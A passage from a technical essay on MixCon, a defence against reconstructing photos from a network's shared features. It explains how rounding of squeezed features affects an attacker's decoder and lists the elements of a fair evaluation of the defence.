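Magnification fails only if something, such as rounding, has destroyed the differences between photos. Suppose the phone rounds each feature to one of 256 levels over a fixed range. Differences that spanned the whole range before the squeeze now span about 18 levels, still enough to tell many photos apart. With only 16 levels, they would span about one, and rounding would erase nearly all of them. Rounding would also blur the differences between classes, because MixCon squeezes those too. And if the phone spaces its levels over the range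 of the squeezed features, the protection disappears, as with any other rescaling.

32-bit features have about 8 million levels between 0.5 and 1, so squeezing them by a factor of 14 barely hinders the attacker. MixCon can still protect the input if training has made the network discard part of the photo, because a decoder would then have no trace of that part to magnify. Training a modern decoder on a MixCon network could show whether the network has discarded anything, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

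A fair test would include the following:

- **A decoder trained on the MixCon network's own features.** The researchers should repeat the training with several amounts of data. If the error is still falling at the largest amount, they have not yet found how much the features reveal.
- **A modern image prior and a control for it.** The control is the same generator with only the class label as input. Any improvement over the control comes from the features, and the rest comes from the generator's general knowledge of pictures.
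- **Larger images.** A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. Faces or medical images would also be closer to the cases where a leak does harm.
- **Worst cases over images as well as attacks.** If an attack fully recovers none of 3,000 randomly chosen photos, the researchers can be 95% confident that it would fully recover fewer than one in 1,000.
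- **More than one measure.** Pixel error and SSIM should appear alongside recognition by at least two judges with different training, since a single judge can reverse the ranking of two networks.
- **Equal effort and equal accuracy.** The researchers should tune every attack separately for the MixCon network and for an ordinary one, and compare networks that classify about equally well, over several values of λ and β.
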